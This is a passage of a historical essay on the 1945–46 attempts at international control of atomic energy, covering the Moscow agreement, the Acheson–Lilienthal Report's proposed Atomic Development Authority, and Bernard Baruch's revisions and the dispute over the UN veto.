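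During the talks, Time reported, Attlee suggested a quicker bargain. The three countries would share their knowledge with the rest of the Security Council if the other members shared their future science, promised to work honestly with the United Nations and, in the Soviet case, were open about their political aims. The three leaders adopted Bush's slower approach instead, and he drafted most of their joint declaration of November 15. The declaration called for a UN commission to make proposals for exchanging basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and using inspection and other safeguards to protect countries that complied. The commission would work in stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began. Until safeguards existed, the three countries would not release detailed information about industrial uses of atomic energy.

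The declaration began by stating that there could be no adequate military defense against the new weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. Three heads of government had now endorsed almost exactly the first two claims of the Los Alamos scientists' slogan. The scientists' campaign may have made these claims easier to state in public, but Bush did not need to learn them from it, since he had told Stimson a year earlier that the American lead would be short.

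### The Cohen–Pasvolsky draft and the senators

On Thanksgiving Day, Time reported, Byrnes decided on his own to arrange a meeting with the British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow. He wanted to repair the damage from London, and atomic energy gave him something to offer. The British had not expected this. In a message of November 30, forwarded by the American ambassador, Winant (1945), they said that the announcement would cause "complete bewilderment" in Parliament. *Duncan to Chifley, Makin and Evatt*, an Australian diplomatic cable, reported that the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, agreed to go only if the talks were exploratory and committed Britain to nothing.

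Byrnes chose two men from his own department, instead of Bush, to draft the American proposal: Benjamin Cohen, its counselor, and Leo Pasvolsky, an economist who had helped plan the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe count their draft as a separate plan because it loosened Bush's stages. Countries could begin exchanging scientists and information before completing a system of safeguards, and one stage no longer had to succeed before another could start. This made the offer more attractive to the Soviets, who would otherwise have had to let in inspectors on the strength of American promises. It also removed the protection that had made the plan acceptable to cautious Americans.

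Byrnes described his intentions to a group of senators shortly before he left. They were alarmed that he might give away information before any inspection was in place, and complained to Truman. Acheson passed the complaint on to Byrnes in Moscow, who replied that he would stay within the November declaration. Time's *Safety in a Package* confirms that he did. The looser stages were dropped. The scientists had spent the autumn telling senators that there was no secret to protect, but had not persuaded them on this point.

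### The Moscow agreement

The Soviets put atomic energy last on the agenda and surprised Byrnes by accepting most of his proposal. They objected mainly to the commission's place within the United Nations. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) show Byrnes, Bevin and Molotov arguing about this at length on December 23. Byrnes had already agreed that the commission would report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, rather than the General Assembly. Molotov also wanted the Council to direct the commission's work. He pointed out that the UN Charter made the Council responsible for peace and security, and said that people would ask why the Council had been bypassed.

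Byrnes feared that a commission would get nothing done if it had to wait for orders from a Council made up of the same countries. Bevin said that many people in England wanted the commission to answer only to the Assembly, and that atomic energy was an industrial question as well as a military one. He suggested letting the Council send the commission special instructions on matters affecting security. Molotov was not satisfied that day, but the final agreement was close to Bevin's compromise and made the commission accountable to the Council "in matters affecting security." Conant, who had come to Moscow as Byrnes's scientific adviser, attended the meeting, but the minutes do not record him speaking. The ministers were arguing about who would oversee the commission and had not reached the technical question of how atomic energy could be controlled.

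The agreement reopened the quarrel at home. The published terms listed four subjects for the commission's proposals, with inspection last, and separately provided that the work should proceed by stages. Time magazine and some senators took the four subjects to be the stages, and the senators concluded that the United States would have to give up information, and perhaps its bombs, before inspections began. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who had delayed the May–Johnson Bill, went to see Truman and Acheson. According to a report preserved in Papers Past, he said afterwards that he had received an official interpretation that there would be full security at every stage and that every stage would come before Congress for approval. The administration had therefore promised the Senate a strict reading of the stages before negotiations with the Soviets began.

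On January 24, 1946, the General Assembly unanimously passed its first resolution, which created the UNAEC. The commission's members were the eleven countries on the Security Council, plus Canada when it did not have a seat there. The resolution repeated the four subjects of the November declaration but did not specify what kind of control the commission should propose. The American government had not decided this either, and on January 7 Byrnes had appointed a committee under Acheson to work it out.

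## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Byrnes asked Acheson's committee only to study the safeguards the United States would need, as a starting point for its future representative on the UNAEC. Ten weeks later the committee went much further, sending him a proposal for an international body that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.

### The committee and its consultants

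Acheson's committee had four other members: Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a lawyer who had served under Stimson at the War Department. At their first meeting, on January 14, they agreed that nobody could design safeguards without a plan for them to protect, and that other countries would expect the Americans to propose one. Acheson wanted outside consultants who could work on it nearly full-time. Groves objected that he, Bush and Conant already knew more about the subject than any panel could, and wanted the committee to do the work itself. He lost the argument, and on January 23 the committee appointed a five-member Board of Consultants.

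The group's chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company and had written a well-known book on management. Charles Thomas, a chemist, was a vice president of Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. Three of the five were company executives, although Wu describes the group as coming largely from the scientific community.

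Lilienthal was the consultants' formal leader, but Zaidi and Dafoe name Oppenheimer as their leader, which fits the way the group worked. Oppenheimer spent much of the first weeks teaching the others nuclear physics. He also tried to teach Acheson and McCloy, using a borrowed blackboard at Acheson's house. Acheson recalled in his memoirs that Oppenheimer finally gave up, saying the two of them seemed to think neutrons and electrons were little men.

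The consultants visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and had full access to the project's secrets. They had expected only to list several possible schemes with the strengths and weaknesses of each, but after a month they agreed on one. Oppenheimer had proposed its central idea, an international authority that would develop atomic energy as well as police it, and he wrote much of the report. Lilienthal's experience probably also helped, since he already ran a public corporation that owned power plants and had a social purpose.

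Barnard and his colleagues took their agreement as a sign that other people would reach the same conclusion if they studied the facts for as long. Their agreement was weaker evidence than they thought, because most of them had learned the subject from Oppenheimer, who also proposed the plan they agreed on.

The committee saw a first draft around March 7 and asked for changes. The consultants revised the report twice before signing it on March 16. All five members of the committee, including Groves, signed a letter recommending it as a framework. Byrnes published it at the end of the month as a basis for public discussion and said it was not yet American policy.

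### Why inspectors alone would fail

Most people who had thought seriously about control imagined a treaty banning atomic weapons, with international inspectors to catch violators. Each country would go on mining its own uranium and running its own plants. The consultants started from this idea too. A technical committee of ten, which the Manhattan Project had set up to study inspection, helped them. Its members included the physicists Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher and Philip Morrison. The consultants concluded unanimously that such a treaty offered "no prospect of security."

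The Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected reliance on inspection alone, partly for technical reasons. A country can get from ore to a bomb by several paths, and no single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch every stage of each path. They would need to understand a plant as thoroughly as the people who ran it. They would also have to keep up with discoveries that a dishonest government would be hiding from them, because they could not look for a kind of factory they had never heard of.

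Barnard and his colleagues thought the human difficulties were worse. A single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping gas through barriers, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. Besides checking meters and accounts, they would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the agents who had enforced Prohibition.

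The underlying problem was rivalry between countries that could legally own plants one step from making bombs. This rivalry would give them strong motives to cheat, and small violations would be hard to tell from legal activity.

Later experience supports only part of this argument. The consultants underestimated how much inspection governments would tolerate. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has found capable inspectors, and many countries have let them into their reactors and fuel plants. But the consultants were right that inspectors who check declared plants can miss what is going on elsewhere. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while the agency was regularly inspecting the sites Iraq had declared.

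They still wanted inspection. Their aim was to find an arrangement that left the inspectors with a small and simple job.

### Safe and dangerous activities

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking some kinds of work away from national governments altogether. It called an activity dangerous if, as it stood or after minor changes, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, making fissionable material in sufficient quantity and quality, and turning that material into a weapon. Mining was therefore dangerous, even though nobody can make a bomb from ore without large plants.

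The Acheson–Lilienthal Report called an activity safe if, under only light supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended. Such activities usually used either small amounts of fissionable material or denatured material, which, according to the report, nobody could use in a bomb without first removing the isotope that made it unsuitable.

| Activity | Class | Reason |
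|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | Tracers contribute nothing to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | They hold and produce too little material |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but marginal | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | They supply the raw material |
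| Enriching uranium in uranium-235 | Dangerous | It makes bomb material |
| Running piles that make plutonium, and extracting the plutonium | Dangerous | They make bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | It leads directly to weapons |

The consultants considered and rejected giving an international body control of all atomic energy activities. They thought that such a broad monopoly would disrupt industry, especially in the United States, and that people would come to resent it and eventually stop supporting the security arrangements too. They also wanted many scientists to work outside the body, partly to keep it from becoming an inbred bureaucracy.

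But safe activities depended on dangerous ones, because the denatured fuel had to be made in dangerous piles, which would themselves generate a great deal of power. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. If atomic power ever became a large industry, roughly half of it would belong to the international body, leaving a considerable share of a country's electricity under foreign control.

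The division also depended on the claim that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants considered fusion, the joining of light nuclei that heats the sun, but thought people might never learn to reproduce the necessary conditions on earth. The United States did so in 1952 with its first large hydrogen bomb. The mistake did little damage to the plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so an authority that controlled uranium would have controlled both.

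### The Atomic Development Authority

The international body, the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, mine and refine the ore, and keep the stocks. It would build and operate all the separation plants and plutonium piles. Its geologists would survey the world continuously for new deposits, and its laboratories would look for better ways to do all of this.

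ADA ownership was meant to remove the need to determine intent, the problem that had defeated inspection. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to find out where the ore is going. If only the ADA may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal, whatever its purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report called the opening of such a mine a "red light." The same rule would apply to a pile or a separation plant, so a violation would be plain long before anyone had a bomb.

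The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also argued that an organization that designed reactors and prospected for ore would attract better people than a police force, and that its staff would recognize a suspicious new technique because they might have invented it themselves. The report wanted the Atomic Development Authority to do research on atomic explosives, the activity closest to weapons, because a body that knew nothing about new kinds of bombs could not tell which materials and plants had become dangerous.

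Countries and companies would lease their fissionable material, always denatured, from the ADA and submit their reactor designs for approval. ADA engineers would visit often to give technical advice, and could look around while they were there. Designers of power reactors might have to build in iron or lead parts that nobody could remove, to leave no room for uranium that would turn into plutonium. The consultants hoped that if the ADA controlled the raw materials well, it would need no other large inspection system.

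The Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would still need to look for secret mines and plants. Its geologists would have a right of access for their surveys, but not to every building in a country. The report suggested that if the ADA had good grounds for suspicion, it could present them to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let the inspectors in. The report did not work out what would happen if the country refused.

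The Acheson–Lilienthal Report is also inconsistent about whether a government could hide a bomb program. Its discussion of the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) says that an effort large enough to be a threat, from mine to bomb, "should be impossible to hide." An earlier passage allows that even a vast effort might be concealed, although the report held that countries could reduce the danger. The Manhattan Project supports the more cautious statement, since it hid enormous plants from the American public for three years, though not from Soviet intelligence. The ADA would have had a better chance than the public of detecting a hidden program, because its geologists would have known where the ore was.

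### If a country seized the plants

The consultants accepted that international control would not keep a government from sending soldiers to seize the plants. They thought a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token." For protection, the ADA's charter, its founding treaty, would spread plants and stocks of material among countries so that none would gain an advantage if the system collapsed.

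Suppose the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) has been running for ten years, and three large countries, A, B and C, each have a separation plant, some plutonium piles and a modest stock of fissionable material on their soil. No country has a bomb. Country A's army then surrounds the plants in its territory and sends the ADA's staff home.

B and C would know within hours, because under the report's plan A has no legal reason to be in the plant. Under an ordinary treaty with national plants, A could have begun by quietly taking plutonium out of a pile it already ran, and the others might not have found out for months.

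A would not yet have a usable arsenal. Barnard and colleagues estimated that it would need "a year or more" to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. They assumed that the ADA had kept its stocks as small as it economically could, had denatured or diluted them wherever practicable, and had designed its plants so that nobody could quickly use them to stockpile bomb material. If A had instead seized the denatured fuel in a licensed power reactor, they expected it to need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. It would have to shut down the reactor, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturing isotope and build a weapons plant.

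The other countries could use that time to threaten A, cut off its trade or attack it with conventional forces before it had atomic weapons. They could also take over the ADA plants on their own soil and start making bombs. If B and C hesitated for two months and then worked as fast as A, they would be two months behind it.

Two months could matter a great deal if only one country had bombs. The balance of plants would therefore protect B and C only if their governments acted quickly, or if A feared their conventional armies in the meantime. A might also start ahead, because before the seizure it could secretly have designed a bomb, made the parts that contain no uranium or plutonium, and trained its engineers. None of this requires a mine or a pile, so the ADA might easily miss it, and A could then have its first bombs in much less than a year. A small country with no plants would have to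 depend on its neighbors.

Even so, the plan would have given far more warning than a ban enforced by inspectors. It would also have made the first move toward a bomb a public act of force, which a government that wanted to keep open the option of building one would have found harder than cheating in secret.

The balance required the United States to let the ADA build plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford in other countries, presumably including the Soviet Union. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* openly explains why. While all the existing plants were in America, other countries could rely only on the Americans' peaceful intentions or on secret programs of their own. The consultants thought the American monopoly would end anyway and preferred that it end by agreement. Anyone who shared Groves's belief that the Soviets were some twenty years from a bomb would see this as giving up a long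 advantage for very little.

### Stages, and the American bombs

None of this could happen at once, and Wu attributes the report's attention to stages to the insistence of Acheson's committee. The United States would hand over information as the ADA came to need it. In the covering letter of March 17, the committee described at least four points at which this might happen:

- During the talks at the United Nations, the Americans would release what other delegations needed in order to judge whether the plan could work.
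- When governments set up the ADA, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
- When it was ready to run plants, it would get the industrial methods.
- It would learn how to build a bomb only at the end, when it took over research on explosives.

The ADA would take control of physical things in a similar order, starting with raw materials, then production plants and finally explosives.

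Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save as much as one year for a country with the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb in five. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build one that fast. The Soviet Union, which had received information from its spies but no such disclosure, tested a bomb about three and a half years later.

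The consultants were less willing to give a number because they did not know how far a rival had got. In December 1945, seven senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer, Harold Urey and Arthur Compton, had sorted the project's secrets into three classes. They advised the government to release the first class promptly and the second eventually, because continued secrecy would hold back American science. The third was to stay secret unless there was effective international control. The consultants found that the United Nations talks would require nothing from the third class and only about a third of the items in the second. The first disclosures would therefore have been limited to information that the government's own advisers already wanted to release.

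The consultants separated the steps that had to come in a certain order from those that diplomats could schedule as they liked. Control of raw materials had to come first, because everything else depended on it. The timing of most other steps would affect whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it worked once they had, so the consultants left that timing to the negotiators.

The most important question the report left open was when the United States would stop making bombs. The plan required it to stop at some stage, and once the plan was in full operation no country could legally own atomic weapons. But the United States did not have to stop when it proposed the plan, or even when the Atomic Development Authority began work. Acheson's committee emphasized that the American government would decide the timing under its own constitutional procedures.

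The consultants assured American readers that they would be safe throughout the transition. Most of the world's plants would remain in the United States for years, so if the plan broke down, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." A Soviet reader could draw the opposite conclusion, because the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists and give up its uranium near the beginning, while the Americans could still be making bombs. The consultants acknowledged that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but they had little to offer the Soviets during the transition.

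### Denaturing

Newspapers liked denaturing more than any other part of the report because it sounded like a technical solution. The term came from the alcohol trade, where manufacturers add a substance to industrial alcohol to make it undrinkable. Adding an isotope to fissionable material would likewise make it unsuitable for bombs, and nobody could remove the isotope with chemistry alone.

Barnard and colleagues were more careful about denaturing than the newspapers were. They wrote that a country could remove the denaturing isotope, but that this would take considerable skill and complex plants, though smaller ones than those at Oak Ridge or Hanford. They also warned that new bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable. They thought this would take a very large scientific effort but was not impossible in principle. Security rules kept them from explaining the details, so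 readers outside the project could not check how useful denaturing would be.

Other scientists soon complained that people were expecting too much of denaturing. On April 9, 1946, the State Department released a statement by a group of project scientists that included Oppenheimer and Thomas. They said that denaturing would make a system of control more flexible but could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war. They added that denatured material could in some cases still make a bomb, though a much less effective one.

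The idea has held up better for uranium than for plutonium. Uranium-235 mixed with enough uranium-238 cannot be used directly in a practical bomb, and most power reactors today run on such a mixture. However, most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium goes into enriching natural uranium to the level that reactors use, so a country with this fuel and an enrichment plant has less than half of the work left to do.

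With plutonium, the added isotope would be plutonium-240. Its atoms sometimes split on their own and give off neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its core. The bomb then blows itself apart early and wastes most of its material. But even this early explosion can equal about a thousand tons of TNT, enough to wreck the center of a city. Later designs also reduced the problem. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb whose plutonium contained far more plutonium-240 than weapons plutonium normally does.

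The failure of denaturing for plutonium would have weakened the plan without destroying it. The consultants had said that the line between safe and dangerous work would move and that the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) had to keep reexamining it. But if power reactors that ran on denatured plutonium were dangerous, the ADA would have had to run them too, which would have brought the plan much closer to the complete monopoly the consultants had rejected because they thought people would not tolerate it.

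### The scientists' share in the plan

Scientists had raised several parts of the plan in their earlier warnings. The Franck Report had suggested controlling uranium at the mine, accounting for every pound of it, and denaturing fissionable material. Bush and Conant had proposed an international office with access to laboratories, and Bush had added the idea of proceeding in stages. At the end of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard and colleagues echoed Bohr's argument that control required openness, writing that lasting control presupposed an "international community of knowledge."

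The consultants' main addition was that an international body should own and develop atomic energy. Franck's group had faced a choice between rationing ore, which ruled out atomic power, and tracking it through every national plant. An international authority that owned the ore and the plants could avoid that choice by producing power without letting any government control the dangerous steps.

The scientists' movement had little direct part in drafting the report. Oppenheimer had stayed out of the Federation of American Scientists, and the consultants got their technical advice from panels that the Army and the Interim Committee had appointed. Some people were active in the movement and also did official work. Morrison served on the Army's inspection committee, and Urey, one of the movement's most prominent speakers, helped to classify the secrets. The report's ideas came from scientists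 who had thought about the bomb during the war, and those ideas reached the State Department mainly through official appointments. The public campaign had at most made it easier for officials to publish such a bold plan.

The Federation received the report enthusiastically and made it the center of its campaign for international control. Federation members had been vague about what world control would involve. Now they had a detailed plan, with the names of Acheson, Bush, Conant and even Groves on the covering letter. Edward Teller, who had refused to endorse world control the previous summer, called the report "a ray of hope" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

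### What the report left open

The consultants offered their work as "a place to begin" and said that other countries should help write the charter. They did not decide what legal form the ADA would take, how it would pay for the mines it took over, or which country would get the first safe power plants. They suggested that part of the United Nations, "perhaps the Security Council itself," could oversee the ADA roughly as Congress oversees American agencies. They did not say whether the permanent members could use the veto if the Security Council took this role, a question that had occupied the foreign ministers in Moscow three months earlier.

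The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also left the fate of the existing American bombs unsettled. It listed the stockpile among the things the United States would have to shut down, transfer to the ADA or see matched elsewhere, but did not say which would happen to the bombs. The ADA could dismantle any bombs it received and put the material into power reactors. If it kept them instead, it would be the only body in the world with atomic weapons, and they would be guarded by the same token force that was too weak to hold a plant.

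The consultants also proposed no punishment for a country that broke the rules. They had designed the system only to give other countries a clear signal and time for "appropriate action," alone or together. Acheson defended this choice, arguing that if a great power seized the plants, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, with or without a penalty clause. This was realistic about great powers, but it gave smaller countries and cautious American senators little reason to believe that anyone would act. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman appointed that March to present the American plan at the United Nations, considered the lack of penalties the report's most serious fault.

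## How Bernard Baruch changed the plan

Truman named Baruch on March 18, 1946, the day after Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes. Baruch was seventy-five and famous. He had made a fortune on Wall Street, run the agency that mobilized American industry in the First World War, and advised presidents of both parties. Byrnes, a friend and fellow South Carolinian, had recommended him.

### Why Truman chose him

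The administration needed someone the Senate trusted, because a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators. Several of them already suspected Byrnes of being ready to give away information before inspections began, and the news about Soviet spies in Canada was only a month old. Wu thinks the administration expected Baruch to win it more freedom to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did promise to confirm him without a hearing, but only after Baruch had assured the committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. The New York Times also approved, crediting him with a "judicial temperament," according to JTA's *Appointment of Baruch as U.S. Atomic Energy Representative Hailed by N.Y. Times*.

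Baruch had enough standing to make demands. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because people might take it for settled policy, which would make him a "messenger boy." He was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes convinced him that his own views would count. Baruch later claimed that Truman had told him to write the American proposal himself, while Truman maintained that the president made the policy. Truman wrote in a private note that Baruch wanted to run the world, the moon and maybe Jupiter.

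Baruch picked most of his advisers from business. John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt were investment bankers, Fred Searls was an executive of the Newmont Mining Corporation, and Herbert Bayard Swope was a former newspaper editor who helped with speeches and publicity. Richard Tolman, a physicist who had advised Groves during the war, became the delegation's scientific adviser.

Baruch's appointment dismayed the people who had worked on the report. Acheson had protested to Byrnes, and wrote in his memoirs that Baruch had largely created his own reputation for wisdom. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him feel sick. Oppenheimer later said that was the day he gave up hope, though he did not say so publicly at the time.

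Baruch asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on as advisers. They declined, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose his policy. Hancock had not wanted the consultants to continue. He thought that scientists, naturally unbending about science, "carry over their inelasticity" into politics and negotiation. He was more welcoming to soldiers. In August he told a group of officers, including Groves, that the delegation wanted their views at any time, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). Baruch told Bush that he knew all he wanted to know about the bomb and considered the rest an ethical and political problem.

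### What he kept and what he changed

In mid-May, Baruch's advisers met Acheson's committee and the consultants for two days at Blair House, the government's guesthouse in Washington. They argued about who should own the mines, whether to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, and whether the treaty should punish violators. Baruch kept most of the report in the proposal he presented a month later.

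| Subject | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The ADA owns or leases every useful deposit and refines the ore | The ADA has "dominion" over supplies, in a form that varies with the deposit |
| The ADA's powers over plants | It owns and runs dangerous plants and licenses safe ones | It manages dangerous plants, owns the fissionable material they make, and licenses safe ones |
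| Research on atomic explosives | Only the ADA may do it | Only the ADA may do it |
| Survey of raw materials | ADA geologists survey the world continuously | The same, but a full account of supplies must come before any plan to produce and share them |
| Punishment of violators | None specified; other countries decide how to respond | The treaty sets penalties for five kinds of offense |
| The veto | Not settled | No veto to protect a violator |
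| American bombs | Production stops at some stage, which the report leaves open | Production stops once control is working and penalties exist |

Baruch's advisers had a practical reason to resist international ownership of every mine. Uranium often occurs in the same ore as other metals, including gold in South Africa, so an authority that owned every deposit might have ended up running gold mines. But looser control would have weakened the report's warning system, in which any mine outside the ADA's hands was illegal. Baruch still called tight control of raw materials the "keystone" of his plan. The negotiators would have had to decide what "dominion" meant, since it could have been almost anything from ownership to supervision.

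The early survey was harder to defend to the Soviet Union. It would have told foreigners where Soviet uranium was and roughly how much bomb material the country could make, while the United States still had the only bombs. American officials were interested in such information. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a note of a talk at Baruch's home on April 5, Oppenheimer himself thought it important to learn what the Soviets had and what they planned to do. But the report had also put control of raw materials first, so Baruch made an existing difficulty somewhat worse.

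### The speech of June 14

Truman approved Baruch's policy on June 7, and the delegation kept it quiet. On June 12, the Australian foreign minister cabled his prime minister that there was "great secrecy" about the statement (Evatt, 1946, *Evatt to Chifley*). Baruch delivered it on June 14 at the UNAEC's first meeting, in New York.

"We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch began, using "quick" in its biblical sense of "living." He told the delegates that science had produced a weapon with no adequate defense against it but did not show how to prevent its use. He said they faced "a problem more of ethics than of physics."

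Baruch then proposed an Atomic Development Authority as a basis for discussion, giving it nearly the same duties as the consultants' report had. He was more cautious than the newspapers about denaturing and thought the public had overestimated it.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the ADA full information on how to produce atomic energy. It would do this only after countries had agreed on an adequate system, got it working effectively and set up punishments for breaking its rules. Until then, the Americans would release information in stages, much as the report had proposed. Baruch added that all of this was subject to American constitutional processes, which meant the Senate could still refuse.

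Baruch wanted penalties for five offenses:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that the ADA owned or licensed
- deliberately interfering with the ADA's work
- running a dangerous project without a license or against its terms

He also suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at the trial of Nazi leaders in Nuremberg. Lippmann had made a similar proposal in *One World or None*. But the Nuremberg defendants were in prison because Germany had lost the war, and nobody could have arrested the leaders of a great power that still had its army.

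In the rest of the speech, Baruch went beyond atomic weapons. He said that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it needed a guarantee against biological weapons, gas and perhaps war itself. He did not make this a formal condition, but a foreign government could reasonably wonder whether it was one. He ended with a paraphrase of Abraham Lincoln, and the speech received enthusiastic coverage in the United States. On June 20, Truman told reporters that Baruch had stated American policy "at the direction of the President," according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1946).

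### The quarrel over the veto

Baruch believed that a treaty without certain punishment was worthless. Countries had tried simply renouncing war and weapons, and the promises had failed. He was probably thinking of the pact of 1928, in which Germany, Italy and Japan had joined other countries in renouncing war. He estimated that a government that seized an ADA plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had secretly prepared, which would leave little time for debate.

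The United Nations Charter made the problem worse, because a permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. Baruch concluded that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, though he said he wanted to keep it for all other subjects. According to the Atomic Archive, he wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties. He did not say in the speech what the penalties would be or whose forces would carry them out.

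Baruch had support from the military. In May he had written to seven senior officers, including Dwight Eisenhower and Douglas MacArthur, to ask how to control atomic energy and outlaw war. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, replied that only fear of punishment would make people want to obey such a treaty. He proposed that a majority of the Council be able to authorize atomic bombing in retaliation for an illegal atomic attack. Leahy thought even the most aggressive countries would hesitate if they were practically certain to face such retaliation.

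Acheson thought Baruch had misunderstood what a voting rule could do. The veto would not matter if a small country broke the treaty, because the great powers could agree to stop it. But if a great power broke it, the others would have to choose between going to war and letting the treaty collapse. Removing the veto would let them vote legally for war but would not give them an army or the will to use it, and if they had both, they could fight despite a veto. Acheson believed that the promise of swift and sure punishment therefore added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly lead the Soviets to reject it. Walter Lippmann made much the same argument in his newspaper column after the speech.

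Hancock had already raised the best reply to Acheson. When he and Oppenheimer talked in April, Oppenheimer seemed confident that Americans would act quickly if a foreign country broke the rules, but Hancock was not. Everyone had known that Germany and Japan were rearming in the 1930s, he wrote, yet other countries had not prepared, and he doubted that the United States would have gone to war even with official proof. He called this "the crux of the issue." A commitment made in advance might have helped, because a government planning to cheat could no longer count on a veto or a long legal argument.

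But Hancock's doubt applied to written penalties as well. In 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland in breach of a treaty that Britain and Italy had guaranteed. The Council of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, found Germany in violation, and nobody forced the troops out. Baruch's clause might have made action against a great power a little more likely, but it would have required the Soviet Union to accept that a council that usually outvoted it could legally authorize an attack on it. Acheson had the stronger case on how to restrain a great power.

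The quarrel also confused two questions. The ADA could not have worked if a single government could veto its inspections or its management of a plant, but the decision to punish a country was a separate matter. *Memorandum of Conversation*, a note by Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly, records that Acheson was still trying to explain the distinction between inspection and enforcement in the autumn. Others in the State Department wanted to postpone the enforcement question. Within two weeks of the speech, Doyle advised Acheson in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* to confine the talks to what an international authority would do, but Baruch had already said publicly that punishment was at the heart of the matter.

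### Baruch's motives

Baruch plainly wanted the plan to be his own. He had complained about being a messenger boy before he had studied the subject closely, and the Department of Energy suggests that publication of the report had limited his options. Enforcement was the one large subject on which he could still make a major change, because the consultants had deliberately said nothing about it. This helps explain why he defended the veto clause so stubbornly. His concern could still have been sincere, since many people who remembered the 1930s believed that unenforced treaties had helped cause the war.

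Some critics suspected Baruch of protecting private industry. He promised "as little interference as may be" with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Bird and Sherwin point out in their biography of Oppenheimer that he had also invested in Newmont, Searls's company, which had interests in uranium. His business interests may have influenced the wording on mines, but they cannot explain the whole plan, because Baruch proposed to take the production of fissionable material out of private hands everywhere, including the United States.

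Baruch also wanted to reduce the risk to the United States, and the evidence for this motive is the strongest. He had promised the Senate that there would be no disclosures without safeguards, and his conditions for giving up the bomb followed from that promise. Leahy wanted him to go further and refuse any limit on bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies, but Baruch did not make that a condition.

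A harsher theory is that Baruch meant the Soviets to refuse. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the historian Nic Lewis as saying it was "pretty well accepted" that they would not agree to the terms on inspection and the veto. TIME had reported in May that American officials saw the bomb as one restraint on Soviet power, so a refusal would not have troubled all of them. But Baruch could have expected a refusal without wanting one. According to Hancock, Oppenheimer had said in April that the report's system was "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system, and that the United States should make an honorable proposal to find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate, yet nobody accuses him of designing his plan to fail. Baruch probably hoped for an agreement that would carry his name, but preferred no agreement to one he thought unsafe.

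### How the scientists responded

Most of the prominent scientists publicly backed Baruch's proposal, whatever they thought of him. The Federation of American Scientists treated it as a continuation of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which it had spent the spring promoting, and kept most of its misgivings about the veto private. Many members were relieved that Baruch had kept the ADA at all. Oppenheimer also continued to support international control publicly and gave Tolman technical advice. He published some of his criticisms in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1948, after the talks had stalled. Summerscales quotes him as writing that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but that Americans also had to ask why they had not succeeded. Oppenheimer thought the United States should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on a United Nations commission.

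Attacking Baruch's demand for punishment was awkward for the movement. In his speech he called for "an international law with teeth in it," and the Oak Ridge scientists had used almost the same phrase the previous November. Members who favored world government could see a limit on the veto as a small step toward it. After the Soviets presented their own plan on June 19, American scientists who criticized Baruch also risked appearing to side with them.

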